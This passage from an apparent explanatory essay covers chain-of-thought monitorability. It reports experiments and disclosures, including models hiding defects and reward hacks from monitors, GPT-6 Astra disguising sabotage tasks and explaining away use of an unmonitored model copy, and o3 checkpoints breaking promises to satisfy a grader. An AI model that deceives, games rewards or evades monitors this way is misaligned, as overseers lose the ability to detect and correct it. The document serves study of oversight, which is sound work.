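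When a defect existed, the model's rate of explicit denial fell from 55.6 to 24.5 percent, and the monitor's recall on the remaining denials rose from 39.5 to 93.1 percent. Results varied widely between runs, and the average denial rate had been lower 200 training steps earlier, at 14.1 percent. Without the constraint on drift from the starting model, the model disclosed every defect. The constraint may have slowed the return to honesty because it tends to preserve the starting model's behavior, and this model started out deceptive. Cundy and Gleave's models started out honest, so a drift limit helped keep them honest.

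In a third experiment, the researchers had trained a model to write shorter and therefore less complete reasoning. On science questions, the repair recovered 56 percent of the lost monitorability and kept 80 percent of the reduction in length. The method also improved models that nobody had deliberately damaged. On three sets of harmful requests, it made both text monitors and an activation probe better at predicting whether a response would be unsafe. But the more informative reasoning was often longer, which makes the model more expensive to run. On a set of ethical questions, the reasoning roughly doubled in length.

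Nearly all the evidence of repair comes from models that researchers damaged on purpose. Anwar, Bakker and colleagues acknowledge that the benefits may not extend to failures that arise naturally in stronger models. They also leave open whether the improvement would survive further training that rewards the model for evading a monitor.

### Paying for an honest confession

OpenAI tested another way to reward disclosure in an experiment published in December 2025. A model first answered a task and was then asked for a *confession*, a separate account of whether it had followed its instructions. A grader scored the confession only for honesty, and that score did not affect the reward for the main answer. A model that had cheated successfully therefore kept its reward and could earn more by admitting what it had done.

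This sets $s$ to zero and makes $b$ positive in the reporting inequality. It is more generous than Kaplow and Shavell's reduced sanction, because the model loses nothing by confessing. The answer's own grader can still penalise a hack that it detects without the confession, so the model has something like use immunity.

OpenAI trained a version of GPT-5 in this way and tested it in situations that tended to provoke hallucination, reward hacking and other misbehaviour. When the main answer contained a lie or left out a failing, the model often admitted it in the confession, and training made the confessions modestly more honest. In many of the cases where it didn't confess, the model seems not to have recognised that it had done anything wrong.

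The scheme needs a grader that can tell honest confessions from false ones, but the grader need not be very accurate. Suppose it rejects a false denial with probability $p$ and wrongly rejects a true admission with probability $e$. An admission earns the reward with probability $1-e$ and a denial earns it with probability $1-p$, so the model does better to admit the hack whenever $p$ is greater than $e$. A grader that catches 10 percent of false denials still makes admission the better choice if it rejects 2 percent of true admissions. But if a hack is so subtle that the grader accepts false denials more often than true admissions, training will favour denial. OpenAI's approach relies on honesty being easier than inventing a cover story, which is most plausible for flagrant cheating.

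A confession, like a monitor kept out of the reward, leaves the hack uncorrected until the developers repair the main grader. Each repair then removes a source of reward because of what the model confessed. It is safer to use confessions after training, for example to discard an answer when the model admits that it cheated.

### Training on some monitors and holding out others

Researchers disagree about whether developers should use any of these signals in training. In *The Most Forbidden Technique*, the blogger thezvi argues for the strictest rule, that developers should train only on a model's final output, and never on how the model produced it or on any technique for discovering how. The essay quotes a 2022 warning by Eliezer Yudkowsky, a prominent writer on the dangers of AI, that "optimizing against an interpreted thought optimizes against interpretability". Yudkowsky's view is that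 training against a detector of bad thoughts produces partly better thoughts and partly bad ones that are harder to detect.

thezvi also counts indirect uses of a monitor's findings as training on it, including the repairs to tasks that worried Korbak and colleagues. By that standard, full separation is nearly impossible for developers who intend to act on what they find. Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deception, makes a narrower claim in a comment that the essay quotes. He thinks that training against a *static* monitor will probably produce a model that hides its hacks, which leaves room for monitors that developers keep improving.

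The bad outcome isn't inevitable, since one of Cundy and Gleave's GRPO models lied in only 8 percent of its answers. They could tell it from the one that lied in 93 percent because each question came with the facts that a lie would contradict. A developer without such facts might see few alarms from either model. The best argument for the strict rule is that training on a detector can fail and also remove the evidence that it failed.

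Leaving a detector out of training also has drawbacks. *When should we train against a scheming monitor* points out that developers learn little more by leaving known misbehaviour in a model, and that doing so may be unsafe. The post weighs the chance that training will fix the model's motives against the risk of selecting for better-hidden deception. *Should We Train Against (CoT) Monitors?* tentatively favours being more open to such training, but concedes that it partly rewards hidden misbehaviour. *Predicting when RL training breaks chain of thought* offers a way to predict which rewards are likely to make reasoning unmonitorable, so developers might not need a single rule for every case.

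*In (highly contingent!) defense of interpretability-in-the-loop ML training* takes a middle position. It accepts the critics' case against simply training language models on detectors of their internal state, but defends research into more careful versions by analogy with the human brain. A person can feel bad just because she believes a distant friend is suffering, so the brain seems to reward or punish some of its own beliefs without making them useless. The analogy is suggestive, but people also avoid thinking about things that upset them, which is close to the evasion critics expect from models.

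A common compromise is to train on some monitors and hold others out, as Cundy and Gleave recommend. Suppose a developer uses one probe in the reward and only records the readings of another, and both flag 40 percent of attempts at first. If the first probe's rate falls to 2 percent but the second's falls only to 30 percent, the model has probably learned to evade the first. If both fall to 2 percent, the model may have become honest, or it may have learned to evade both. The developer then needs a check that depends on neither probe, such as tests the model has never seen.

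The second probe is therefore most useful if it fails for different reasons from the first. Two probes trained on the same examples and the same layer of the network would probably miss the same lies. The experiments on open models used a text monitor in the reward and held out activation probes, which is a more promising combination. Prasad and colleagues also held out some probes, but all their probes read activations and were trained on Gemini's labels, so they may make some of the same mistakes.

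Keeping a monitor out of training also protects it only from the training that developers intend. Evan Hubinger of Anthropic, whom thezvi also quotes, warns that a sufficiently capable deceptive model could keep its deception out of its written reasoning even if nobody had ever penalised that reasoning.

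## What AI developers do and what their disclosures show

Commercial developers train models on far more tasks than these experiments used, and they rarely know in advance which tasks a model can cheat on. Since 2025, several developers or their staff have said that rewards should generally not depend on a model's reasoning. Anthropic and OpenAI have also disclosed that they accidentally let some reasoning affect rewards. These disclosures concern models that people use, but most don't include a second copy of the model for comparison, which made the experiments easy to interpret.

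### Preferences more than promises

After their 2025 experiment, OpenAI's researchers advised against strong pressure on the chain of thought. In July 2025, a paper by Korbak and colleagues offered the rest of the industry a more cautious version of that advice. Its 41 authors included eleven people at Google DeepMind, six at OpenAI and five at Anthropic. They asked developers to measure monitorability, publish the results in *system cards* (the safety documents that accompany new models) and use them when deciding what to train and release. If monitorability fell during training, for example, a developer might return to an earlier version of the model. They did not ask for a firm ban on grading the reasoning. The authors wrote as individuals, so the paper does not commit their employers to anything.

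The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, took a similar position in its *Issue Brief: Chain of Thought Monitorability* on 27 January 2026. The Forum asks developers, "all else equal", not to train reasoning to "look nice". It accepts training that improves outputs and actions, so it doesn't rule out the ordinary reinforcement learning that shapes reasoning indirectly. It declines to recommend that companies publish their models' raw reasoning, because public scrutiny would give them a reason to tidy it up. It also acknowledges that future research may favour grading the reasoning even if that weakens monitoring.

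OpenAI's September 2026 proposal for safety cases recommends hiding a model's step-by-step reasoning from automated graders. Its *GPT-6 Astra System Card*, from the same month, calls preserving monitorability a core goal. The card says OpenAI won't accept further decline in it "beyond a limit" without new ways to show that a model's good behaviour carries over to new situations. Gizmodo's *OpenAI says humans need to be able to monitor how AI thinks* points out that the card doesn't explain how OpenAI might define that limit.

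Anthropic has given less weight to protecting the chain of thought from training. According to Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes*, this was not a top priority because Anthropic's risk report doesn't rely much on the chain of thought being monitorable. When Anthropic trained Claude Opus 4, it seems not to have decided whether to avoid training against the chain of thought.

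Google DeepMind's position is less clear. Its staff helped write the 2025 paper and Google belongs to the Forum, but neither the paper nor the Forum's document requires the company to keep its models' reasoning from its graders. In aviation, by contrast, the ban on using pilots' reports for enforcement became a federal regulation in 1979.

### How the reasoning reached the graders

Pilots send safety reports to NASA rather than to the agency that can punish them. In AI training, the same company holds the model's reasoning and calculates the reward, so separation depends on each task's scoring code receiving only the parts of the transcript it should. A single programming mistake can break that separation.

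Anthropic reported such a mistake in the training of Claude Mythos Preview, where about 8 percent of episodes exposed the model's reasoning to the reward. The same error affected Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 and went unnoticed for a long time. According to a statement quoted in a reader's comment on Redwood's post, the error occurred in operating graphical interfaces, office work and a small set of science and engineering tasks. An earlier, separate error in training Opus 4.6 affected less than 0.01 percent of samples, concentrated near the end of training.

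Redwood Research speculates that many teams were building tasks in parallel and nobody was responsible for checking all of them. It thinks somebody could have found the larger error in a few hours by reading exactly what the scoring code received in 100 random attempts. If 8 percent of attempts are affected, the chance that 100 random attempts include no example is about 1 in 4,000. If only 0.01 percent are affected, 100 attempts would include an example about 1 percent of the time, and a reviewer would have to read roughly 30,000 for a 95 percent chance of finding one. Redwood therefore suggests checking the end of training more closely, since what happens there may influence the finished model more.

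In the same post, Redwood praised OpenAI for apparently keeping its models' reasoning free of such pressure. OpenAI later built a system that searches training runs for graders with access to reasoning, and found that some of its released models had been affected. For GPT-5.4 Thinking, the affected grader scored 1.5 percent of attempts. Redwood had judged OpenAI partly by how readily its models admitted bad intentions in their reasoning. The error may have been too small to affect those admissions, but specialists following the subject closely couldn't detect it from outside the company.

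The 8 percent and 1.5 percent figures measure how often the reward process had access to the reasoning, not how much the reasoning affected the score.

### How much harm the exposure did

OpenAI's first piece of evidence was that access to the reasoning had no easily measured effect on the scores. Graders that saw the reasoning agreed with graders that didn't about as often as two graders without access agreed with each other when their prompts differed slightly. The second piece of evidence was that monitorability stayed fairly constant during the affected training. OpenAI also reran the training of a related model, GPT-5.4 Instant, and found its monitorability score unaffected. That rerun is the closest any of these disclosures comes to a controlled comparison, but OpenAI didn't repeat it for GPT-5.4 Thinking.

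This evidence and OpenAI's later training experiments removed about 80 percent of the extra concern that the error had caused Redwood Research's reviewer. Most of the remaining concern was that training might have suppressed rare admissions, such as a goal that the model mentions once in a thousand attempts. If the grader lowered its score only for those admissions, it would change 15 scores in every million across all of training, so graders with and without access to the reasoning would almost never disagree. (Redwood's review gives a figure ten times higher, but 0.1 percent of 1.5 percent is 15 in a million.)

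Redwood estimated that there was perhaps a 3 percent chance that training had suppressed something of this kind. Such a model would probably still reveal any plan to do damage. The main loss would be early evidence of bad motives. Models trained on its outputs might also inherit the problem.

Even a weak effect could add up over a long training run, but OpenAI treats the amount of training as commercially sensitive. Redwood guessed that the run might have involved ten trillion tokens (the word fragments that models read and write). If the reasoning changed the grader's verdict on 1 percent of the affected attempts, the attempts with changed verdicts would contain 1.5 billion tokens. OpenAI's comparison of graders wasn't precise enough to rule out a 1 percent disagreement.

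OpenAI staff told Redwood that they considered the scenario about rare admissions unlikely, but said they couldn't share the reason. Before publishing their post, they also added answers to Redwood's most important questions. Even so, Redwood concluded that the post wouldn't convince a reader who suspected OpenAI of choosing its evidence selectively. A company's statement that it looked for harm and found little is more credible when outsiders can see how thoroughly it looked.

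Redwood also warned activists and company staff against focusing too much on accidental grading. OpenAI sometimes trains new models on the outputs of older ones, which can pass on uninformative reasoning. Training pressure on outputs can also spread to the reasoning. Either effect could easily matter more than a grader that sees 1.5 percent of attempts. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood makes a similar judgement about Anthropic. He thinks its models reveal less in their reasoning than OpenAI's do, and that the main reason is that they don't distinguish strongly between thinking and answering. They sometimes do their thinking in the answer, so training the answer to look good also affects how they think.

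Anthropic's error affected only some kinds of task, which might allow a useful comparison. One reader suggested testing whether models control their reasoning differently in programming, where nothing was exposed. A difference would suggest that the exposure did harm, but finding none would prove little, because obfuscation can spread between tasks and programming tasks differ from office tasks in many other ways.

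### Changing only the reasoning

Redwood's other proposal is to test the scoring code directly. A developer takes a finished attempt, changes only the reasoning, keeping the model's actions and final answer the same, and then runs the scoring code on both versions. If the code never uses the reasoning, the scores should match. In the notation of the reward formula, the test checks whether $R(c', y) = R(c, y)$ for altered reasoning $c'$ and the same output $y$.

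If the grader only runs unit tests, any difference in score exposes a leak. A language model used as a grader may give different scores to identical transcripts, so the developer has to score each version repeatedly and compare the averages. Suppose the model's scores have a standard deviation of 1 point on a ten-point scale. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting a half-point shift at the usual 5 percent significance level, the developer would need about 63 scores for each version. Detecting a shift of 0.01 points would take about 157,000 for each. The test can therefore find large leaks with relatively few scores, but by itself it can't rule out the tiny effects that worried Redwood.

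Some of the altered versions should contain an admission of cheating or a worrying goal, because replacing one harmless explanation with another wouldn't expose a grader that reacts only to confessions. Where possible, it is simpler to inspect the code and confirm that the grader never receives the reasoning.

Redwood estimates that a process to catch most faulty tasks before training would have taken a couple of person-weeks to set up, which is very little for a large developer. But the test detects only direct use of the reasoning, so a grader that reads only the answer would pass even if it put indirect pressure on the reasoning.

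### Encouraging measurements before Astra

In December 2025, OpenAI published a broader way to measure monitorability in *Monitoring Monitorability*, a paper by Guan, Wang and colleagues. One model performs a task, and a second model answers a question about what the first did, such as whether a hint changed its answer, which theorem it used or whether it cheated on a coding task. The researchers then compare the second model's answer with an independent label.

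Their score combines the share of positive cases the monitor catches with the share of negative cases it correctly clears. In its simplest form, the score is the product of the two. A monitor that catches 90 percent of cheating and clears 80 percent of honest attempts scores 0.72, while one that flags everything scores zero. Unlike plain accuracy, this score doesn't change merely because cheating becomes more or less common.

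The results, summarised in OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability*, were fairly reassuring. Longer reasoning was generally easier to monitor, and reinforcement learning at the scale used at the time didn't appear to make monitoring harder. In April 2026, OpenAI released datasets and code from the tests so that other developers could report comparable results. It also added scores to the system cards of several older models.

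OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that’s good* was similarly optimistic in March 2026. GPT-5.4 Thinking followed instructions about its reasoning only 0.3 percent of the time when the reasoning was 10,000 characters long. According to The Decoder, reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers reduced models' ability to control their reasoning by more than a factor of ten. The Decoder reports that the best score in the March study was 36.1 percent, but Shivam's *Future AI models may lie to appear safe in tests* puts it at about 15.4 percent.

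OpenAI's next flagship model showed that further reinforcement learning could do considerable damage, which a developer might not have expected from these measurements.

### Astra writes less and controls it better

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026. On the December tests, monitors that read only the model's chain of thought did worse than they had with its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, at most lengths of reasoning. Monitors that could read everything, including the model's actions, generally did worse too.

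Most of the gap arose because Astra wrote shorter reasoning that left out the evidence a monitor needed, and sometimes wrote no reasoning at all. When OpenAI compared long reasoning of similar length from the two models, the difference largely disappeared in several test environments but remained in two. In one of these, a patient's stated opinion shifted Astra's answers to health questions, but Astra's reasoning gave what looked like an independent medical rationale.

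On coding tasks that no honest solution could pass, Astra tended to describe its workaround as normal code organisation, whereas Sol more openly described bypassing the constraint. OpenAI doesn't consider Astra's descriptions necessarily deliberate obfuscation, but they have much the same effect on a monitor.

Monitors given only the models' actions did better with Astra than with Sol, but part of this improvement is misleading. In one test, both models leaked the same confidential figures. Sol hid them with subtle methods such as acrostics and image captions, while Astra scored better because it usually put them in encoded comments that were easier to notice.

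*Controllability*, the ability to follow instructions about the reasoning itself, changed much more. When the reasoning was 750 to 1,250 tokens long, GPT-5.5 Thinking followed the instruction 1.7 percent of the time, Sol 16.1 percent and Astra 60.9 percent. When Astra was told to alternate capital and small letters, it worked through a physics problem in lines such as "SuRvIvAl PrObAbIlItY" and reached the right answer. When it was asked who was known as the masked man on the white horse and told to think about anything else, its reasoning described a sunlit desk with a ceramic mug, and it still answered correctly.

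The second example is less alarming than it looks, because the question mostly requires recalling a name. OpenAI found no sign that Astra could hide the reasoning needed for a hard task inside unrelated text. The comparison by length is also imperfect, because Astra usually writes less than Sol, so its reasoning of a given length may come from harder problems or higher effort settings. Following an instruction may also change how much a model writes. But the increase appeared in all three sets of questions and all eight types of instruction, and it is too large to dismiss on these grounds.

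Controllability matters most if a model uses it to avoid detection. In the March study, telling models they were being monitored had little effect on their controllability. In one of OpenAI's tests of Astra, just mentioning a reasoning monitor could make the model shorten its reasoning disproportionately, and it then occasionally got past the monitor. OpenAI also saw some cases where Astra knew it was being monitored and tried to evade the monitor without being told to. It didn't see this with Sol.

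OpenAI also tested how well Astra could evade monitoring when told to. It gave Astra real coding work in a reconstruction of OpenAI's own systems, along with a secret task such as disabling monitoring or transferring protected model weights. Astra was much better than Sol at hiding the secret task from monitors that read only the model's reasoning, especially when it had step-by-step guidance. A sensitive monitor designed for the test, which read the full record, missed almost nothing. OpenAI's production system, which must pick out the alerts urgent enough to page the security team, sometimes gave Astra's sabotage a lower priority.

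In one case, Astra sent requests to an unmonitored copy of a model and described this as a narrow test within legitimate benchmark work. Even a specialised monitor that could see the full record of what Astra had done accepted the explanation.

These tests show what Astra can do when asked to hide something, but not how often it would do so unprompted. Still, *Astra is hard to monitor* argues that OpenAI seems to be playing down how much monitorability it has lost. The undisguised evasion tests make it hard to have much confidence in a monitor that reads only the reasoning.

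### Fewer flags from a less revealing model

OpenAI released Astra partly because its other tests suggested that the model misbehaved less than Sol. In a simulation of 54,218 internal coding tasks, Astra received 34 flags for serious misbehaviour and Sol received 73. But OpenAI says it identified misbehaviour in this coding work by judging the chain of thought, and Astra's chain of thought reveals less.

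If the monitor caught both models' misbehaviour equally well and raised no false alarms, Astra misbehaved about 53 percent less often than the other model. But the two models could have misbehaved equally often if the monitor was less than half as likely to catch Astra's misbehaviour. Such a large difference in detection seems unlikely for acts such as deleting data without permission, which are visible in the model's actions, but the count of flags alone isn't enough to rule it out.

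Tests based on actions are more informative here. In one, OpenAI gave the models extremely difficult hacking problems and planted an easier, forbidden route to the answer. On the hardest cases, Sol tried the forbidden route 55.4 percent of the time and Astra never did. OpenAI warns that the test covers only two planted services and provides little evidence about other settings.

Outside testers got more mixed results. The UK AI Security Institute put Astra in simulated hacking exercises where internet access seemed to have been left on by accident. When the instructions didn't mention the internet, Astra attacked simulated targets outside the exercise in 60 of 499 attempts. When they more explicitly ruled it out, it did so in 2 of 500. In a sample of attempts more likely to provoke such attacks, Astra always considered what was within scope in its reasoning, so investigators could still get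 useful information from reading it.

Apollo Research ran its own tests over three days. Astra wrote that it might be under evaluation in 41.1 percent of samples at one high effort setting and 50.6 percent at the highest. Apollo concluded that low rates of misbehaviour in its tests were not substantial evidence about Astra's alignment either way.

### Possible causes of the decline

OpenAI says it is fairly confident that Astra's training included no significant direct grading of its reasoning. If that is right, keeping the reasoning away from the graders didn't prevent a large loss of monitorability. It may still have reduced the loss, but nobody trained a second Astra with its reasoning included in the reward for comparison.

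The statement also doesn't rule out the indirect pressure seen in the experiments on output penalties. OpenAI says it penalises cheating and unauthorised actions when they arise in training. Those penalties may also have changed Astra's reasoning, but the system card doesn't establish that they did. It does report that Astra's control over its reasoning increased during reinforcement learning, unlike that of earlier models, and that the increase accompanied a greater ability to do tasks without written reasoning.

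Critics have concentrated on Astra's design. Kahn (2026), in *Reports OpenAI's Astra model uses a new more efficient AI architecture*, describes *recurrent depth*, a method OpenAI used in part of the model. A conventional language model passes information through its layers once for each token it writes. Understanding AI's *OpenAI’s ironic credibility problem* explains that recurrent depth sends information from a later layer back to an earlier one, so the model does more computation before writing the next token. A model with 100 layers used twice might reason nearly as well as one with 200 layers, while needing less memory.

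This could weaken Korbak and colleagues' necessity argument, because a model that can do more thinking between words relies less on the written text as working memory. The Frontier Model Forum had asked developers, again other things being equal, to prefer designs that force long reasoning through the text. In one independent test, Astra's odds of completing a reasoning task without a chain of thought were 8.6 times those of the next best model. For example, if that model completed 20 percent of the tasks, Astra would complete about 68 percent.

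OpenAI disputes that the design explains the change. Jakub Pachocki, an OpenAI executive, said the depth of Astra's computation was within a factor of two of GPT-4's. Gizmodo reports that Tomek Korbak, then an alignment researcher at OpenAI, attributed the decline to more intelligent models, not to architecture. In the system card, OpenAI says it is quite confident that architecture doesn't account for the increase in controllability. But the ability to follow instructions about written reasoning is different from the ability to work without written reasoning, so recurrent depth might have affected one more than the other.

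OpenAI returned to the question in a November 2026 study of its models from GPT-5 to GPT-6 Astra. According to Inc. Russia, the study attributes the decline to architecture, training methods and attempts to save computing power, as well as to growing capability. It also found that, in some tests, models with more control over their reasoning were no better at evading monitors. A high controllability score is therefore an indirect warning sign and doesn't show that a model is deceiving anyone.

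The cost of computing may be the hardest of these causes to remove. OpenAI had found that a smaller model with long reasoning can sometimes match a larger one with short reasoning and is easier to monitor. But the smaller model uses more computing power, which the developer pays for on each of millions of requests, while better monitoring may help only when something goes wrong.

Astra and its predecessors differ in many ways, so comparing them can't show how much each cause contributed to the decline. A developer could learn more by training smaller models that differ only in whether they use recurrent depth, learn from older models' outputs or receive penalties for bad answers. Publishing those comparisons would let outsiders check the explanation as well as the decline.

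### Who can check the account

Outsiders depend heavily on what companies choose to share. Redwood reviewed OpenAI's error because OpenAI sent it a draft. Apollo could read Astra's reasoning during its tests but had no access to Sol's, so it compared Astra with the older GPT-5.5. A company that published nothing about accidental grading might have made no mistakes or might never have looked for them. Ranking developers by the errors they disclose would be as misleading as ranking Edmondson's hospital units by their recorded mistakes.

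Employees can sometimes fill in what official disclosures leave out, but they must weigh the personal consequences. Around the start of October 2026, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang, who all co-wrote the July 2025 paper. According to Understanding AI, they had been pressing for industry-wide commitments to preserve monitorability. Korbak believes OpenAI fired him for raising concerns about declining monitorability. OpenAI says the three mishandled sensitive information and that the dismissals were unrelated to safety concerns, but the researchers dispute its account.

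Other employees can't easily tell which account is right. OpenAI says it encourages internal discussion and forgives mistakes made in good faith. But it both hears employees' concerns and decides whom to discipline, as the FAA did when it first asked pilots to report their own violations.

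## Whether people and models conceal for the same reason

An OpenAI employee who reads about the three dismissals may keep her concerns to herself, whatever the company's real reasons were. Nobody has punished her for speaking up, but she thinks someone might. A model's reasoning can become less revealing without the model expecting punishment, because training makes low-scoring attempts rarer. This happened in the toy model of hacking and disclosure.

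These two routes to concealment, *expectation* and *selection*, are hard to tell apart while the agent's beliefs about the penalty are accurate. They lead to different predictions when the beliefs are wrong:

| What the agent believes | What is true | If expectation drives concealment | If selection drives it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disclosure is safe, because someone promised immunity | Disclosure lowers the reward | Disclosure continues | Disclosure falls |
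| Nothing about any penalty | Disclosure lowers the reward | Disclosure continues | Disclosure falls |
| A monitor punishes disclosure, according to rumour | There is no monitor | Disclosure falls | Disclosure doesn't change |

The first two cases differ once the agent discovers the penalty. A pilot who learns that a promise was false has reason to distrust the next one. A model may also learn that a promise was false. According to *Noticing the Watcher*, frontier models that had been assured their reasoning was private could infer a hidden monitor just from how it blocked their attempts.

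The FAA's 1975 programme resembled the third case, because the immunity was real but pilots didn't trust it. The third case is also the most informative for models, because selection alone can't explain why a model responds to a monitor that has never affected its reward.

### Models that read about a monitor

Haskins, Chughtai and Engels (2026) created such a case with *synthetic document finetuning*, which is further training on invented documents that present some claim as true. They first used documents to teach models to hide known product defects from customers. They then trained one version of each model on more documents about hiding defects, and another on the same number of documents about a monitor that checks the chain of thought for signs of deception and about models being shut down when it finds them. None of the documents contained examples of disguised reasoning.

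Undetected deception increased in all eight models tested. In OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b, it rose from 3.1 to 50.9 percent of the cases where the product had a defect. The next table covers all of that model's responses, including cases with no defect. The last column is calculated from the other two.

| Version of gpt-oss-120b | Deceived and caught | Deceived and missed | Share of deception caught |
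|---|---|---|---|
| Read only about hiding defects | 44.7% | 1.7% | 96% |
| Also read about the monitor | 12.0% | 25.7% | 32% |

The second version deceived customers somewhat less often, but the monitor caught only about a third of its deception. *Monitorability Is Trainable* used the same recipe to make the concealing model that it later repaired, and its monitor caught a similar share of that model's deception.

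The monitor-aware version still used its reasoning. With reasoning, it deceived customers undetected 25.7 percent of the time, but when Haskins and colleagues turned the reasoning off, it deceived customers only 16.6 percent of the time. Its reasoning revealed the defect less often than the first version's did. Another language model judged whether each chain of thought could have come from a case with no defect, and ruled this out for 93.8 percent of the first version's reasoning and 38.4 percent of the monitor-aware version's.

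Concealment was harder when the model needed its reasoning to carry out the misbehaviour. In a second task, the model had to build a complete command for stealing credentials. Reading about the monitor reduced detection by 7.4 percent on turns where the model stole credentials, compared with 22.5 percent on other turns, where it could stop mentioning its secret task.

Across the eight models, those with more control over their reasoning also hid more. The correlation was 0.80, although with so few models the true value could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.2 to 0.96. The correlation is a reason to take GPT-6 Astra's greater control seriously, especially since mentioning monitoring sometimes led Astra to shorten its reasoning.

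These results show that a model can start to conceal before anyone penalises its reasoning, but it is less clear that the model expected a sanction. Haskins and colleagues say it may instead have learned a simpler habit of avoiding certain concepts. A reader of their post suggested that the model, which had been instructed not to confirm internal information to outsiders, may have applied the same rule to its reasoning once it had learned that a monitor reads it. That explanation still depends on what the model believes about its readers, but it doesn't require fear of being shut down. Having a third version of the model read about a monitor whose findings never have consequences could help separate these explanations. If that version hid just as much, the threat of shutdown would matter little.

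The researchers also caution that their documents gave the models much more concentrated exposure to the subject than ordinary training would, and that real monitors are probably better than theirs. They present the work as showing what can happen, not what today's models are likely to do.

### Adding a real penalty

Haskins and colleagues then combined the belief with an actual penalty. They trained gpt-oss-120b by reinforcement learning on programming problems with a loophole that let it rewrite the tests. A monitor lowered the reward whenever it found reasoning about rewriting the tests. Versions that had read about the monitor learned to hack without detection roughly 40 percent faster than the controls, although both started at similar rates. The result is an average over five runs of 150 steps.

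The controls, which had not read the documents about the monitor, also learned to hack undetected. Selection alone was therefore apparently enough, as predicted in the second row of the first table. Belief in the monitor sped up the learning, perhaps because the monitor-aware model produced more attempts with clean-looking reasoning early on, which gave the algorithm more of them to reinforce. If so, even a weak tendency to hide can matter a great deal once there is a penalty.

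### Copies with opposite beliefs

A model that does what its developers want and a model that does whatever it thinks will be rewarded behave identically as long as the grader rewards what the developers want. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026), a study by Apollo Research and OpenAI, told the two apart by giving two copies of the same model opposite beliefs. One copy read documents in which the grader rewards finishing the task at all costs and OpenAI's leadership wants honesty. The other read documents in which the grader rewards honesty and the leadership wants the task finished.

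They needed both parties in the documents because a belief about the grader alone would be ambiguous. A model that learns that the grader likes a certain style of code might adopt it to please the grader, or might infer that users like it too. If $R(G_f, D_{\neg f})$ is how often a model shows behaviour $f$ when it believes that the grader wants $f$ and the developer wants the opposite, the measure is

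$$R(G_f, D_{\neg f}) - R(G_{\neg f}, D_f)$$

A positive number means that the model sides with the grader.

In the main test of honesty, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a file-editing tool that it needed to finish its coding task. The researchers tested saved versions, or *checkpoints*, from a training run of OpenAI's o3 that aimed at capability and included no safety training. At an early checkpoint, the copy that believed the grader wanted the task finished broke its promise 40 percent of the time, and the copy that believed the grader wanted honesty broke it 24 percent of the time. At a late checkpoint, the figures were 87 and 9 percent, so the gap had grown from 16 points to 78. The gap also grew in a second test, where the model could avoid trouble by falsifying reports to a regulator.

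The late checkpoint broke its promise about as often before reading any documents as it did when it believed the grader wanted the task finished. Most of the change therefore came from the other copy, which became much more honest. It is encouraging that a belief about what the grader rewards can make a model behave better, but this also suggests that the honesty could disappear if the model's belief changed.

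Højmark and colleagues tested whether the model had simply become more suggestible by planting beliefs about harmless matters, such as the choice of quotation marks. During training, the model increasingly sided with the grader against users, OpenAI's leadership and a fictional European law. Its preferences among the other three changed comparatively little, whereas a model that had only become more suggestible would have followed every authority more closely.

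The evidence comes from a single training run and mostly from short tasks. Planting a belief also requires further training, which could change the model in unintended ways. The researchers had to revise their documents many times before the method worked reliably. If another model showed no gap, it would therefore be hard to tell whether it wasn't trying to satisfy the grader or hadn't learned the belief.

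The experiment also did not test concealment from a monitor. The late checkpoint often stated its choice openly in its reasoning, and in one transcript it called its plan "explicit deception" before carrying it out. It may have had no reason to think the grader would read its reasoning. So a model can be very sensitive to what it believes a grader wants and still reveal that sensitivity in its chain of thought.

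### How selection can produce expectation

The o3 copies were never rewarded for acting on their new beliefs, so selection can't directly explain why they behaved differently. But the tendency to follow the grader had grown during reinforcement learning. Most likely, training reinforced a general habit of working out what the grader will reward and doing it, because this habit earns reward on many tasks, and the copies then applied it to their new beliefs.

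*The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* (Mallen and Shlegeris, 2025) offers a framework that fits this explanation. Reinforcement learning favours whatever patterns inside a model lead to well-rewarded behaviour, and one such pattern could be a tendency to choose actions that the model believes will earn reward. In the version on Redwood Research's blog, Mallen and Shlegeris call this a motivation, but only as a way to predict what a model will do. They don't claim that the network contains anything like a belief or a motive.

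Other researchers doubt that reward usually becomes something a model aims for. Turner argues in *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022) that reward "chisels cognitive grooves into an agent". For example, rewarding a robot for picking up rubbish strengthens whatever computations led it to recognise and collect rubbish. The robot does not have to want the reward, or even represent it. The question post *When is reward ever the optimization target* relays an objection from the writer Gwern, who holds that reward is the target for a broad range of reinforcement learning algorithms.

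The o3 result doesn't settle this dispute, because the experiment doesn't distinguish a model that follows the grader for its own sake from one that does so as a means to something else. It does show that "grooves" can include a general sensitivity to what the grader rewards. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (2026), a shorter account of the same study, describes a case in which a user asked a late checkpoint for a random odd number. A stray block of data indicated that a grader rewarded even numbers, and the model answered 4.

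A model can also hack without any such sensitivity. If it has learned to skip difficult tests by habit, it will skip them whatever it believes about the grader. But in two models that Redwood Research trained to hack, the habit seems to have come with greater sensitivity to the grader. On one point of coding style, the average gap in the grader's favour was 86 points in the hacking version of gpt-oss-120b and 33 in the original. In Kimi K2.5, another open model, the gap was 15 points in the hacking version and 2 in the original.

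### People also learn by reinforcement

The contrast with people is less sharp than it seems, because a child who has been shouted at several times for confessing may stop confessing without weighing the consequences each time. de Font Reaulx describes reinforcement learning as a leading framework for modelling natural agency, and asks what in us corresponds to the reward. Reward seems both to provide the signals that change our behaviour and to be something we try to achieve. Turner and Gwern's disagreement about machines is largely about whether the same thing plays both roles.

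Selection can also lead an institution to record fewer of its errors, even if no one in it learns to hide them or knows why others were dismissed. In a hypothetical group of 100 hospital managers whose units make equally many errors, half are candid and record most errors, while the other half record few. Each year the hospital group dismisses the 25 managers with the most recorded errors and hires replacements who resemble those who remain. The share of candid managers falls from half to a third after one year and a ninth after two.

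When a human institution loses information after introducing a penalty, employees' fear is only one possible cause. The experiments with children and auditors changed what people expected and measured their answers soon afterwards, so they mainly tested the effect of expectation. Years of records from airlines or schools can reflect both expectation and learning from past results. Kentucky's teachers, for example, may have coached students deliberately, or they may have kept using whatever lessons had raised scores the year before.

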